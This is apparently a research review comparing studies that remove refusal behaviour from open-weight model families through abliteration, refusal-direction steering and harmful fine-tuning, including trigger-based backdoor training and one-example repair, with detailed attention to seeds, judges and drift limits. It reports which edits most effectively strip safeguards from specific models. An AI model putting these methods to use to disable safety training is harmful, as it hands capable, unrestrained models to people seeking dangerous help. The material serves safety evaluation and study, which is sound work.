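Most removal studies alter each model once, although the alteration usually involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples or the edits a search tries. Young repeated ten edits on the two smallest models with a different random seed, the number that fixes these choices. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2.

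Young estimates from these repeats that a single run has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two independently edited models then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so two standard deviations is about 26 points. The falls for Qwen and Mistral in the table differ by 6.5 points, which is far too little to rank the two models.

The published error bars don't include run-to-run variation. Young's 95% interval for the edited Qwen model, 44.3% to 50.6%, covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of requests. The estimate of run-to-run variation is rough. It comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and its interval is 6.4 to 16.1 points. The variation may also be smaller for models that refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing, but ten pairs of runs were too few to tell whether it is.

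A single fine-tuning run can also mislead. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on harmless instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model's score for fulfilling unsafe requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers, since repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores. Every combination became substantially less safe, so one run may be enough to detect a large effect, but it is not enough to decide which of two families lost more safety.

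The measured refusal also depends on how hard the researchers searched for an edit that removes it. In Young's study, the best edit left Qwen3.8-27B refusing 14.0% of requests, but an edited version published by someone else refused only 1.4%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. The published versions' ordinary answers differed more from those of the original models, but their capability changed little. The refusal that remains after a limited search is therefore an upper limit on what would remain after a better one, and a model family can appear resistant because the search method suited it poorly.

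### Which requests?

Changing the test requests can reverse a result. Young combined 772 requests from four public benchmarks with 200 requests for malicious code. After steering-type edits to both models, Gemma 4 31B's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than Gemma 2 27B's on the code requests but 7 points lower on the public ones. The combined difference, about 5 points higher, is far from the result on either set and depends on the mix of requests. The code requests, which Young compiled personally, also account for about half of the average difference between the older and newer unedited models in the main study.

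Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar reversal after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics. By the end of training, the model was less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another.

Public benchmarks may favour newer models, because developers can train on the test requests or close paraphrases of them. All four of Young's public sets came out before the oldest model in the study, so any of the ten developers could have trained on them. Researchers can also contaminate their own tests by choosing an edit on the same requests they later use to evaluate it. Young used separate requests for choosing edits and evaluating them, and flagged the 44 test requests that overlapped with the data used for editing.

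### Did the refusal direction matter?

Some steering studies repeat the intervention with a random direction to check whether general disruption caused the loss of refusal. In Leung's experiment, the random direction left refusal of harmful requests intact. In the transfer from Mamba to Mistral, however, a random direction produced nearly half the attack success rate of the mapped direction, so only the rest of the mapped direction's success rate is clearly due to the choice of direction.

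A random direction can also be too weak a control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, it accounts on average for 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so projecting it out removes almost nothing. The refusal direction may account for much more. A fairer control would remove an equally large component unrelated to refusal. When researchers add a direction instead of removing one, they can match the two sizes by rescaling.

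The equivalent control for fine-tuning is to train on data that should teach the model nothing new. Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in their two datasets, then trained it on its own answers. It lost far less safety than when trained on the original answers, which suggests that the content or format of those answers caused most of the loss. A comparison between families needs this control for each family, because the same dataset may be closer to one model's normal style than to another's.

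### What else did the edit change?

An edit that wrecks a model will also stop it refusing, so studies also report scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Across Young's 42 edited models, the average change on five such tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. One additional edit of Gemma 4 31B, corrected for a feature of that model's architecture, removed more refusal but lowered scores by 21.4 points on average and by 53 points on one programming test.

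Many tools try to prevent such damage by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and edited models on harmless requests. If the original gives token *i* probability *pᵢ* and the edited model gives it *qᵢ*, the divergence is

Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

The KL divergence is zero when the original and edited models assign the same probability to every token. If there were only two possible tokens, an edit that changed their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20% would produce a divergence of 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04.

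To save time, these tools often calculate the divergence for only the first token of the answer, which can miss answers that begin normally and go wrong later. Young found that this number had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03), and the two largest losses occurred in models that had stayed within the limit. Divergence measured over whole answers correlated somewhat better (−0.48).

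Capability tests don't catch every side effect either. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model. Each version received the same analysts' notes on 60 Warsaw shares over 18 weeks and had to bet on whether a share would rise or fall. Although the original models never refused this task, the abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's stated confidence fell by 0.008, while Qwen's rose by 0.109.

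The models still followed the required answer format, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. But each family had only one edited version, and Young's repeats suggest that another edit of the same model might behave differently. The opposite changes in confidence are therefore weak evidence of a difference between families.

Fafuła also found that the first run of the abliterated Gemma was faulty. The model's files included an outdated chat template (the code that formats a conversation for the model) that inserted stray symbols into the instructions. Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the original template. Without a token-by-token check of the input, the template's effect would have been mistaken for an effect of the edit.

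### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison between families should give each model's refusal rate before and after removal, not only the difference, so that readers can calculate the change on whichever scale they need. It should report harmful compliance and incoherent answers separately from refusal. It must also use the same system prompt, chat format, sampling method and number of attempts throughout, and state what they were. Young took one response per request, always choosing the most probable token, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, so those results may not hold for the same models in normal use.

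Young proposes that audits of abliteration use at least two kinds of edit, two random seeds per model and method, two automatic judges, requests from more than one source, and more than one limit on how far the edited model may drift from the original. Young also recommends that people label a sample of the responses on which the judges disagree and a smaller sample of those on which they agree. Young's study had no human labels and used only one seed for the larger models.

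For fine-tuning, the counterpart of the drift limit is the amount of training. A family that still refuses after a little training may stop refusing entirely after slightly more, so a study should report refusal rates at several points during training. It should also use the same training examples for every family.

Two seeds per model are too few to detect modest differences between families. With a standard deviation of 9.2 points per run, the two-run averages of two models must differ by more than about 18 points to meet the two-standard-deviation rule. Detecting a 10-point gap would take seven runs of each model.

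## How little fine-tuning removes refusal in each family?

Fine-tuning on ten to thirteen harmful examples can make an open-weight model answer requests it used to refuse. Researchers have reported this for Llama, Qwen, GLM, Mistral and Gemma models. But two teams that fine-tuned Gemma models of the same generation and size got opposite results.

### Thirteen examples and four families

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) on 390 harmful questions with answers, 30 from each of 13 categories. They compared the models using six fine-tuning methods. Four were supervised adapter methods (LoRA and three others that also train only a small number of parameters). The other two were preference methods, which trained the model to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal. These were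 DPO and a method, called the combined method here, that also rewards the model for imitating the harmful answer.

The team then asked each model 1,900 unsafe questions from four public benchmarks. They labeled each answer safe or unsafe by a majority vote of three classifiers: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard. The majority vote matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 answers.

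LoRA fine-tuning on 13 training examples, one per category, substantially raised the share of unsafe answers in every model except Gemma 2. The effect levelled off at about 65 examples. The paper's summary lists only Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 as badly compromised by 13 examples. It may leave out Mistral because that model already gave unsafe answers to 53% of the questions before any fine-tuning, so the share had less room to rise.

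With all 390 examples, the shares of unsafe answers were:

| Model | Before | Most effective adapter method | All weights trained | DPO | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 76% | 74% | 41% | 76% |
| GLM-4 9B | 25% | 75% | 80% | 43% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 78% | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 11% | 51% | 23% | 80% |

None of the adapter methods got Gemma 2 above 11%, but the combined method made it as unsafe as any other model in the study. The combined method trained less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and still had a larger effect on Gemma, so the number of trained parameters can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. DPO can make a refusal less likely without making a harmful answer likely, whereas the combined method does both.

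They illustrate this with a test question, reading out the words that Gemma's intermediate layers favoured. The later layers still favoured apologies after LoRA, but favoured hesitant words after DPO and words belonging to a harmful answer after the combined method. This is only one example, but it fits the scores in the table.

A second training set, with 100 examples from another source, gave weaker results overall but the same pattern. Only the combined method had much effect on Gemma 2, raising its unsafe answers from 2% to 54%.

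The researchers used the same default settings for every model, so their experiment tests whether settings transfer. The adapter settings that worked on Llama, GLM and Mistral did not work on Gemma 2, but fine-tuning Gemma with a different objective removed most of its refusals.

### How far each model had to move

Gemma 2's resistance to LoRA is hard to judge because it started from a much lower rate of unsafe answers than the other models. LoRA raised its rate from 2% to 9% and Llama's from 35% to 74%, an increase more than five times as large in percentage points. In log-odds, however, Gemma moved by 1.5 and Llama by 1.6, compared with 1.1 for Mistral and 2.2 for GLM-4. Llama needed a shift of only 0.6 to reach 50%, while Gemma needed 3.8. LoRA may therefore have weakened refusal by a similar amount in both models, but not by enough to change most of Gemma's answers.

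This calculation probably makes the other models look less responsive than they are. No method pushed any model much above 80%, which suggests that the test has a ceiling. For example, answers to legal and health questions often counted as safe even after refusal had been successfully removed. A model that starts near the ceiling can't shift much further. But another adapter method moved Llama by 1.8 in log-odds and Gemma by only 0.1, so the starting point doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

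The same training may also have changed Gemma less than the other models in general. LoRA lowered the average score on four capability tests by 8.7 points in both Llama and GLM-4, by 4.2 in Mistral and by 3.0 in Gemma. This pattern fits that explanation, but the figures are a rough guide at best because much of Llama's loss came from answers in the wrong format.

After LoRA removed refusal, the other three models, Llama, Mistral and GLM-4, gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate as one another in each category of harm, although their original safeguards had differed considerably. Zhang and colleagues think the training data determined this pattern. They suspect that differences in safety data explain Gemma's resistance, but could not test this because the developers have not published the data.

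### Does "Gemma resists" survive?

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, propose a way to protect refusal during fine-tuning. To have something to compare it with, they also fine-tuned five undefended models with LoRA, using ten synthetic harmful examples. They tested the results on three benchmarks of harmful requests:

| Model | Attack success rate after ten examples, lowest to highest benchmark |
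|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.6–78.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.5–74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0–75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0–79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.5–76.0% |

According to these figures, Gemma 2 9B lost its refusals about as completely as Llama and Qwen did. The five models were within five points of each other on each benchmark, which is too close to rank them given the variation between runs that Young found with steering.

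Model size doesn't explain the disagreement over Gemma, because both teams tested a 9-billion-parameter version, and both fine-tuned it with LoRA. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, because the team that failed to remove refusal used 390 examples and the team that succeeded used ten. The test requests differed, but both teams drew on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, and Asif and Amiri's Gemma 2 9B had an attack success rate of 69% on AdvBench alone.

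Different scoring may explain part of the gap. For the undefended models, the attack success and refusal rates in Asif and Amiri's results always sum to 100%, so Asif and Amiri apparently counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. Zhang and colleagues counted only answers that the classifiers rated unsafe. If the fine-tuned Gemma often gave evasive or useless answers, Asif and Amiri's method would produce a much higher success rate.

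Asif and Amiri also report a separate harmfulness rating, in which 67% of the undefended Gemma 2 9B's AdvBench answers scored at or near the top of the scale. The rating is hard to trust as evidence that the answers were harmful, because it conflicts with the refusal count for the defended version of the same model. In that version, 98.7% of responses were refusals, yet 22.6% of all responses were rated at or near maximum harmfulness, so at least a fifth must have been counted as both.

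A difference in training strength is the most plausible explanation for the rest. The number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model was trained, because researchers can repeat a small set many times and vary how much each step changes the weights. A model shown ten examples 100 times processes as many examples as one shown 1,000 examples once. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that Gemma's resistance depends on the training, since its rate of unsafe answers reached 51% when they trained all the weights on the same data.

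The evidence therefore shows only that Gemma 2 9B kept most of its refusals under one set of default adapter settings, while three other models lost theirs. It does not show that the Gemma family as a whole resists refusal removal. The narrower finding also relies on a single reported score for each combination of model and method, although the second training set makes a fluke less likely. Resolving the disagreement would require training the same copy of Gemma on both teams' data, scoring it with both measures, and recording its refusals as training proceeds.

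Neither team tried fewer than the ten or thirteen examples reported here, so these results set only an upper limit on how many examples are needed to remove refusal. The minimum could be lower for any of these families and could differ between them.

### One example to repair the damage

A different team, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, studied how to restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning. They first trained three models on 100 harmful examples, then repaired each with a single example of a refusal. A classifier judged the answers to 330 harmful requests at every stage. The attack success rates were:

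| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The harmful training removed nearly all refusals in every family, so the method transferred. But such uniform success makes it hard to compare how much training each family needs, because a model that needed five examples and one that needed 80 would look the same after 100.

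A less direct attack in the same study showed larger differences between the families. The researchers trained the models to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the attack success rate was 12.4% in Llama (11 points above the original model), 45.5% in Mistral (22 points above) and 58.2% in Qwen (46 points above). Llama therefore confined the new behaviour to the trigger much better than Qwen did. This might mean that Llama's refusals are harder to remove, or only that it learned to distinguish requests with the trigger from those without it more accurately.

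The repair worked in all three families with the same refusal example and training settings, so the settings transferred here. It also worked on models that had been trained on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. The repaired models performed about as well as before on ordinary tasks, so they had not learned to refuse everything.

After repair, the original differences between the models returned, with Llama the safest and Mistral the least safe. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' evidence that harmful fine-tuning leaves intact much of what a model needs to refuse. The repair is useful to a company that has damaged a model by accident, but it does not protect against someone who wants the refusals gone, since that person has no reason to apply it.

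### Losing refusal by accident

Studies disagree about which families are most fragile when the fine-tuning data are harmless. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and the first-generation Gemma 7B on about 20,800 examples from one of two cleaned conversation datasets. They used two adapter methods, one of them LoRA, and two prompt-based methods, which leave the model's weights unchanged and train a few artificial tokens placed before the user's text.

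The team repeated each setting three times. Of the 264 resulting models, they discarded 29 that crashed or could no longer hold a useful conversation, and tested the other 235 on 330 harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Before fine-tuning, 93.9% of Llama's responses were safe, compared with 92.1% for Gemma, 83.9% for Qwen and 55.2% for Mistral.

On average, safety fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The average conceals large differences between models:

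- Llama was stable under all four methods.
- Qwen improved slightly, and its results varied little (a standard deviation of 5.8 points).
- Mistral varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. Adapter methods often made it safer and prompt-based methods often made it much less safe.
- Gemma was the only model with a significant average decline, and it became less safe in all 11 categories of harm.

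Gemma resisted harmful fine-tuning in one study but was the most fragile family under harmless fine-tuning in another. These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because Gemma 7B is older than Gemma 2 9B and was trained differently. Gemma 7B's safety also stayed close to its starting level with LoRA and the other adapter method. It fell mainly with the prompt-based methods, which Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test.

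The averages also cover different experiments, because Taraghi and colleagues trained the other three models with DPO but could not do so with Gemma for technical reasons. DPO results varied much less than those from supervised training, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points against 9.9. Gemma's average therefore leaves out the settings that tended to change safety least, which may make its decline in safety look larger relative to the others.

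In a smaller follow-up, the team trained 96 more models on programming examples. Overall safety fell significantly compared with the original models, but it did not differ significantly between programming and conversation data under matching settings.

Llama looks much less stable in *Safety at One Shot*. Its three harmless training sets covered database queries, school mathematics and conversation summaries. Training on summaries raised the attack success rate most, from 1.5% to 30.9% in Llama 3.1, from 23.6% to 45.2% in Mistral and from 12.1% to 33.9% in Qwen2.5. On all three training sets, Llama's rate rose by more percentage points than Mistral's or Qwen2.5's, but it started so low that it was still the lowest or close to it.

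Even the same model and dataset can give very different results. *Safety at One Shot* reports an attack success rate of 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Asif and Amiri trained the same model on the same dataset and report 34% to 39%, depending on the benchmark. Their Gemma 2 2B reached 39% to 46%. The gap between the two studies' Llama results is several times larger than the gap between Llama and Gemma in Asif and Amiri's study.

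Studies report very different levels of safety for Llama 3.1 8B even before it is modified. The original model's rate of unsafe or successful answers is 1.5% in *Safety at One Shot*, 7% in one of Asif and Amiri's experiments and 35% in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. Much of this variation must come from the choice of test requests and judges.

Taraghi and colleagues used the same settings for every model, apart from the missing DPO runs, so their study tests whether the side effects of particular settings transfer between models. These side effects often do not transfer, so testing a harmless fine-tuning recipe on Llama reveals little about how the same recipe will affect Mistral.

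### Fine-tuning and steering on the same models

Most studies apply either fine-tuning or steering, so it is hard to tell whether a family that loses refusal easily under one also does so under the other. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) applied both methods to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

The study fine-tuned models on either 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or 50 or 1,000 examples with only safe answers. Its software searches automatically for suitable fine-tuning settings. For steering, the study used abliteration, with a new refusal direction for each model. It therefore tests whether the two methods transfer, but provides little evidence about whether fixed settings do.

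The team used a language model to help write 1,111 test questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automatic evaluator to judge whether each answer complied. On the biology questions, most of the original Llama models complied less than 5% of the time, although Llama 3.3 70B complied considerably more often. After refusal removal, compliance reached up to 95%.

Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. The safety gap is the increase in this product after refusal is removed. It grew with model size in both families. Larger models also know more, so the gap can widen with size even if refusal is equally easy to remove from every model. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama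 model to about 85% in the largest. If removal brought both to 95% compliance, their effective dangerous capability would be 0.52 and 0.81.

The product is also only a rough proxy for danger, because a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open-ended harmful ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may overestimate what the models can do.

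Fine-tuning and abliteration differed most clearly in their effect on the quality of ordinary answers. Another language model rated the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliterated models scored about the same as the originals. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed under either method, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage from fine-tuning.

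This seems to conflict with Lermen and colleagues, who found no loss of general ability after fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 70B. But their standard tests of knowledge and common sense may be as insensitive to this damage as the multiple-choice questions were. Their model was also large, and Dombrowski and colleagues found the smallest losses in large models.

Abliteration failed on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model in the range. The search in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no direction that both separated refused from answered requests and could be removed without changing the model's behaviour on harmless ones. The failure could be due to very small models in general, this particular model, or the search.

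The team also failed to produce a good abliterated version of the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. The original was too big for their hardware, and their abliteration software did not support the compressed copy they used instead, so the failure is not evidence that the model resists steering. They fine-tuned the compressed copy with separate code. The study therefore has no usable comparison between the two methods for the models at either end of the range.

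## Does steering work when the direction is found anew in each model?

Steering removes refusal in nearly every open-weight model tested if researchers compute the direction, and choose where and how strongly to apply it, separately for each model. If they compute a new direction but keep the location and strength fixed, some models lose much of their refusal and others lose none. Two studies from 2026 illustrate the difference. Hadetskyi and colleagues applied one fixed procedure to 24 models, while Young searched separately for a good edit in each of ten models.

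### One procedure, 24 models

The 24 models came from ten developers. The smallest was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the largest was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with about a trillion. Hadetskyi and colleagues used the same prompts to compute every model's direction, edited each model at six strengths, and tested the edited models on 360 harmful requests from three public benchmarks.

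Neither a model's size nor its family predicts how much steering reduces refusal. Refusal fell by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in the slightly larger Qwen3-14B. It fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2 and not at all in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Of the six Qwen3 models in the survey, Hadetskyi and colleagues rated one highly susceptible, three partly susceptible and two resistant. In the Gemma 3 models, the drop ranged from about 48 points in the 1-billion-parameter version to about 13 in the 27-billion one. Only the Phi models from Microsoft (both above 20 points) and the Mistral models (both below 1) gave consistent results within a family, and the survey included just two of each.

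The ratings are less reliable than the measurements. The paper describes Gemma 3 27B's refusals as collapsing in every category of harm, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 13 points. It also calls GLM-4.7 fully resistant in one place and partly susceptible in another.

The team's phrase matching may be off by several points, but that is too little to explain the gap between the two Qwen models. A bigger problem is that the team computed its directions from prompts about cybersecurity, because the company wanted a model that would help with authorised security testing but still refuse other harmful requests. Early trials with more general prompts had removed refusal on all topics. A small drop in this survey may therefore mean that the direction was too narrow for that model, not that the model's refusal is hard to remove.

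The edits weren't very selective. Averaged over all 24 models, refusal of requests for misinformation fell the most, by 22.3 points, compared with 15.5 for cybercrime, 13.3 for chemical and biological weapons and 8.2 for copyright. Refusal of copyright requests rose in some models.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of test requests. Kimi K2's refusal of cybersecurity requests fell by 93 points on the team's own test set but by 37 on the public benchmarks. Hadetskyi and colleagues observed that edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to find the direction. If so, some of the variation between models could come from differences in how far their refusal generalises from cybersecurity to other subjects.

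The survey also shows that results can depend heavily on which layers are edited. In nine of the models, the team compared two rules for choosing the layers. In the most responsive models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, one rule reduced refusal by up to about 70 points more than the other. (This comparison must have used different requests from the main results, in which no model's refusal fell that much.) Using only the worse rule, a team would have classed some of these models as resistant. Mistral Large, however, continued to refuse under both rules.

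### Ten models, with a search in each

The developer of a newer editing method had reported that edits based on a refusal direction increasingly fail on recent models, and Young tested this claim. The study paired an older and a newer release from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral), all with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and added a pair of smaller Qwen models.

Every model received at least four kinds of edit. Three remove estimated refusal directions. The first removes the difference-of-means direction, the second does the same but is designed to disturb ordinary behaviour less, and the third removes several directions at once. The fourth, a newer method, adjusts the weights so that harmful requests produce internal outputs similar to those of harmless ones, without estimating a direction. Its changes have a higher rank than those of the other three.

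For each model and method, an automated search tried the same number of candidate edits. Young kept the candidate with the fewest refusals among those that stayed within a common limit on how far the model could drift from the original. The design therefore holds the effort constant, but lets the settings vary from model to model. The table gives the percentage of 972 new harmful requests that each model refused, first for the older release and then for the newer one:

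| Older → newer release | Unedited | Plain direction | Refined direction | Several directions | Higher-rank edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
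| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

Refusal was harder to remove from the newer release in some comparisons and easier in others. Averaged over the direction-based edits, the newer release kept 37 points more refusal than the older one in OLMo, 11 more in the larger Qwen pair, 5 more in Gemma and 1 less in Mistral. After the higher-rank edit, the difference ranged from 26 points less in Gemma to 34 points more in the larger Qwen pair. Only five of the 16 comparisons in the four larger pairs show a difference greater than the 26 points that chance variation between runs could plausibly produce.

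The table gives firmer evidence that the method transfers. In all ten models, at least one of the edits reduced refusal to 27% or less, from starting rates between 56% and 90%. Picking the best edit after seeing the test results makes the method look slightly more effective, but an attacker could do the same.

The edit using the refined direction left the least refusal in five of the ten models, the higher-rank edit in four, and the edit using several directions in one.

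On Gemma 4 31B, the result depended heavily on the choice of edit. The model refused 89.3% of requests before editing, 90.1% after the plain edit and 0.6% after the higher-rank one. The plain edit did not transfer to Gemma 4 in this study because the search found nothing that noticeably reduced refusals without far exceeding the drift limit. The higher-rank edit also went slightly over that limit when Young measured it again, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven but hardly explains a gap of almost 90 points. The refined edit, which also removes a difference-of-means direction, lowered refusal to 40.4%.

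Some newer releases also refused more before any edit. Mistral Small 3.2 started 17.9 points above its predecessor but ended at about the same level, so its refusals were, if anything, easier to remove. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model started 13.1 points higher, slightly more than the average difference that remained after the direction-based edits.

### Two verdicts on the same OLMo release

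The OLMo pair is the clearest case of one kind of edit working less well on a newer release. Before editing, the older and newer models refused almost equally often (83.2% and 84.1% of requests). The refined direction edit reduced the older model's refusal rate by 96%, to 3.6%, and the newer model's by 23%, to 65.0%.

This 61-point difference is more than twice the 26-point threshold. The average increase after direction-based edits also appeared on both the public requests and the malicious-code requests, and was 32 points instead of 37 when scored with a second automatic judge. Correcting for the way OLMo models normalise their layers' outputs barely reduced the gap.

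The higher-rank edit, however, left refusal rates of 13.3% in the older model and 10.8% in the newer one, a difference well within chance. This evidence suggests that refusals in Olmo 3.1 became harder to remove by editing a single direction, but not harder to remove overall. An attacker or developer who tried only the refined single-direction edit would think refusals were much harder to remove than they are.

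The ranking of the edits also reversed between the two releases, with the refined direction working better than the higher-rank edit on OLMo 2 and far worse on Olmo 3.1. A team that chose between them by testing on the older model would have picked the worse one for the newer model, even though the two models share a developer, a size and a name.

A developer can test several methods with little computing time. On one data-centre graphics processor, the search took a median of 18 minutes per model for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the higher-rank one.

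### Why do two studies disagree about Mistral?

Mistral's models were the most resistant family in the survey and among the easiest to edit in Young's study. The closest comparison is between two consecutive releases of the same size:

| | Fixed procedure | Tuned edits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B |
| Prompts behind the direction | Cybersecurity | Harmful requests in general |
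| Place and strength of the edit | Same rule for every model | Searched for in each model |
| Test | 360 requests, phrase matching | 972 requests, automatic judge |
| Fall in refusal | Less than 1 point | 45 to 70 points |

Differences in scoring are too small to explain why the studies disagree by at least 44 points. In Young's data, phrase counts and the judge differed by an average of 7 points per model.

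Young's plain direction edit, the closest to what Hadetskyi and colleagues did, lowered refusal in Mistral Small 3.2 from 73.6% to 28.5%, so Young's more sophisticated edits can't be the whole explanation either. Those edits, the refined direction and the higher-rank edit, lowered refusal further, to 4.0% and 4.2%.

Mistral may have changed its safety training between the two releases, though this is not very likely. Mistral Small 2409, which is older than both, also lost most of its refusals in Young's study, so version 3.1 would have to be an exception between two responsive releases.

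The remaining differences between the studies are the prompts used to compute the direction and the settings for where and how strongly to apply it. Both changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. The survey's results suggest that both matter, with its early trials supporting the role of the prompts and its comparison of layer rules supporting that of the settings. Mistral Large kept refusing under both layer rules, which points to the prompts as the cause in that case, although neither rule involved a search like Young's.

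Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that automated tools can remove refusal from Mistral Large, but say these tools remove it in every category, which did not suit their purpose. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their results suggest. The method transfers to Mistral models, although one fixed set of choices did not. Confirming this would require running both procedures on Mistral Small 3.1 and changing one element at a time.

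### Similar disagreements over Qwen

Qwen models have a mixed record too. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) applied the same recipe to several models, including Llama 3.3, GLM-4 and a Qwen3 model. Refusal of harmful requests fell in GLM-4 and fell more in Llama 3.3, but did not fall in Qwen3. In the 24-model survey, by contrast, Qwen3-8B was among the most responsive models.

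The study used only 50 harmful requests per model. At that sample size, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The scoring was better than in most work of this kind. Two people labelled 200 responses and agreed on 195, and the language model used as the main judge matched their labels closely.

The way Agnihotri and colleagues describe finding the direction may matter more. They subtract the average activation for harmful requests from the harmful set and the average for harmless requests from the harmless set, then combine the sets and take the direction along which the data vary most. Other researchers use the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction, but this subtraction removes that difference from the data. The direction that Agnihotri and colleagues remove is the main way in which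 prompts vary within the two sets, which may have more to do with refusal in one model than in another. The result for Qwen3 is therefore weak evidence that its refusal resists the standard method.

Better tuning also reduces refusals in an older Qwen model, Qwen2.5 32B. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* reported that interventions on the refusal direction had little effect in this model. In Young's study, it still refused 47.4% of requests after the plain edit, but only 3.9% after the refined edit.

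Even with tuning, results vary depending on who runs the edit. In Young's study, Qwen3.8 27B still refused 40.4% of requests after the higher-rank edit. A publicly available version made with the same method and default settings refused 26.4% of the same requests. Young's figure is the main evidence that the newer Qwen model resists this edit, so the apparent resistance may be partly due to chance in one run.

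### The cost to other abilities

An edit can remove refusal in two families and damage only one of them. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, examined four publicly available tools across 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though only one tool ran on all 16. Young measured refusal after editing in eight of the models and compared abilities before and after editing in three.

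The largest differences appeared in school mathematics. One tool searches automatically for a good edit, while the other two in this comparison make a single pass. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Model | Unedited | Search-based tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

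Yi's score fell by 18.8 points after editing with the search-based tool, while Mistral's barely fell. Yi's loss is far larger than the test's margin of error, but it comes from a single edited model and the single-pass tools did not reproduce it, so the cause may be that particular edit rather than Yi itself.

The single-pass tools seem to harm a model's abilities less, but the main refusal results cover only the search-based tool. An edit that changes a model very little will preserve both its abilities and its refusals. Without both measurements for each tool, the table can't show which one better removes refusals while preserving abilities.

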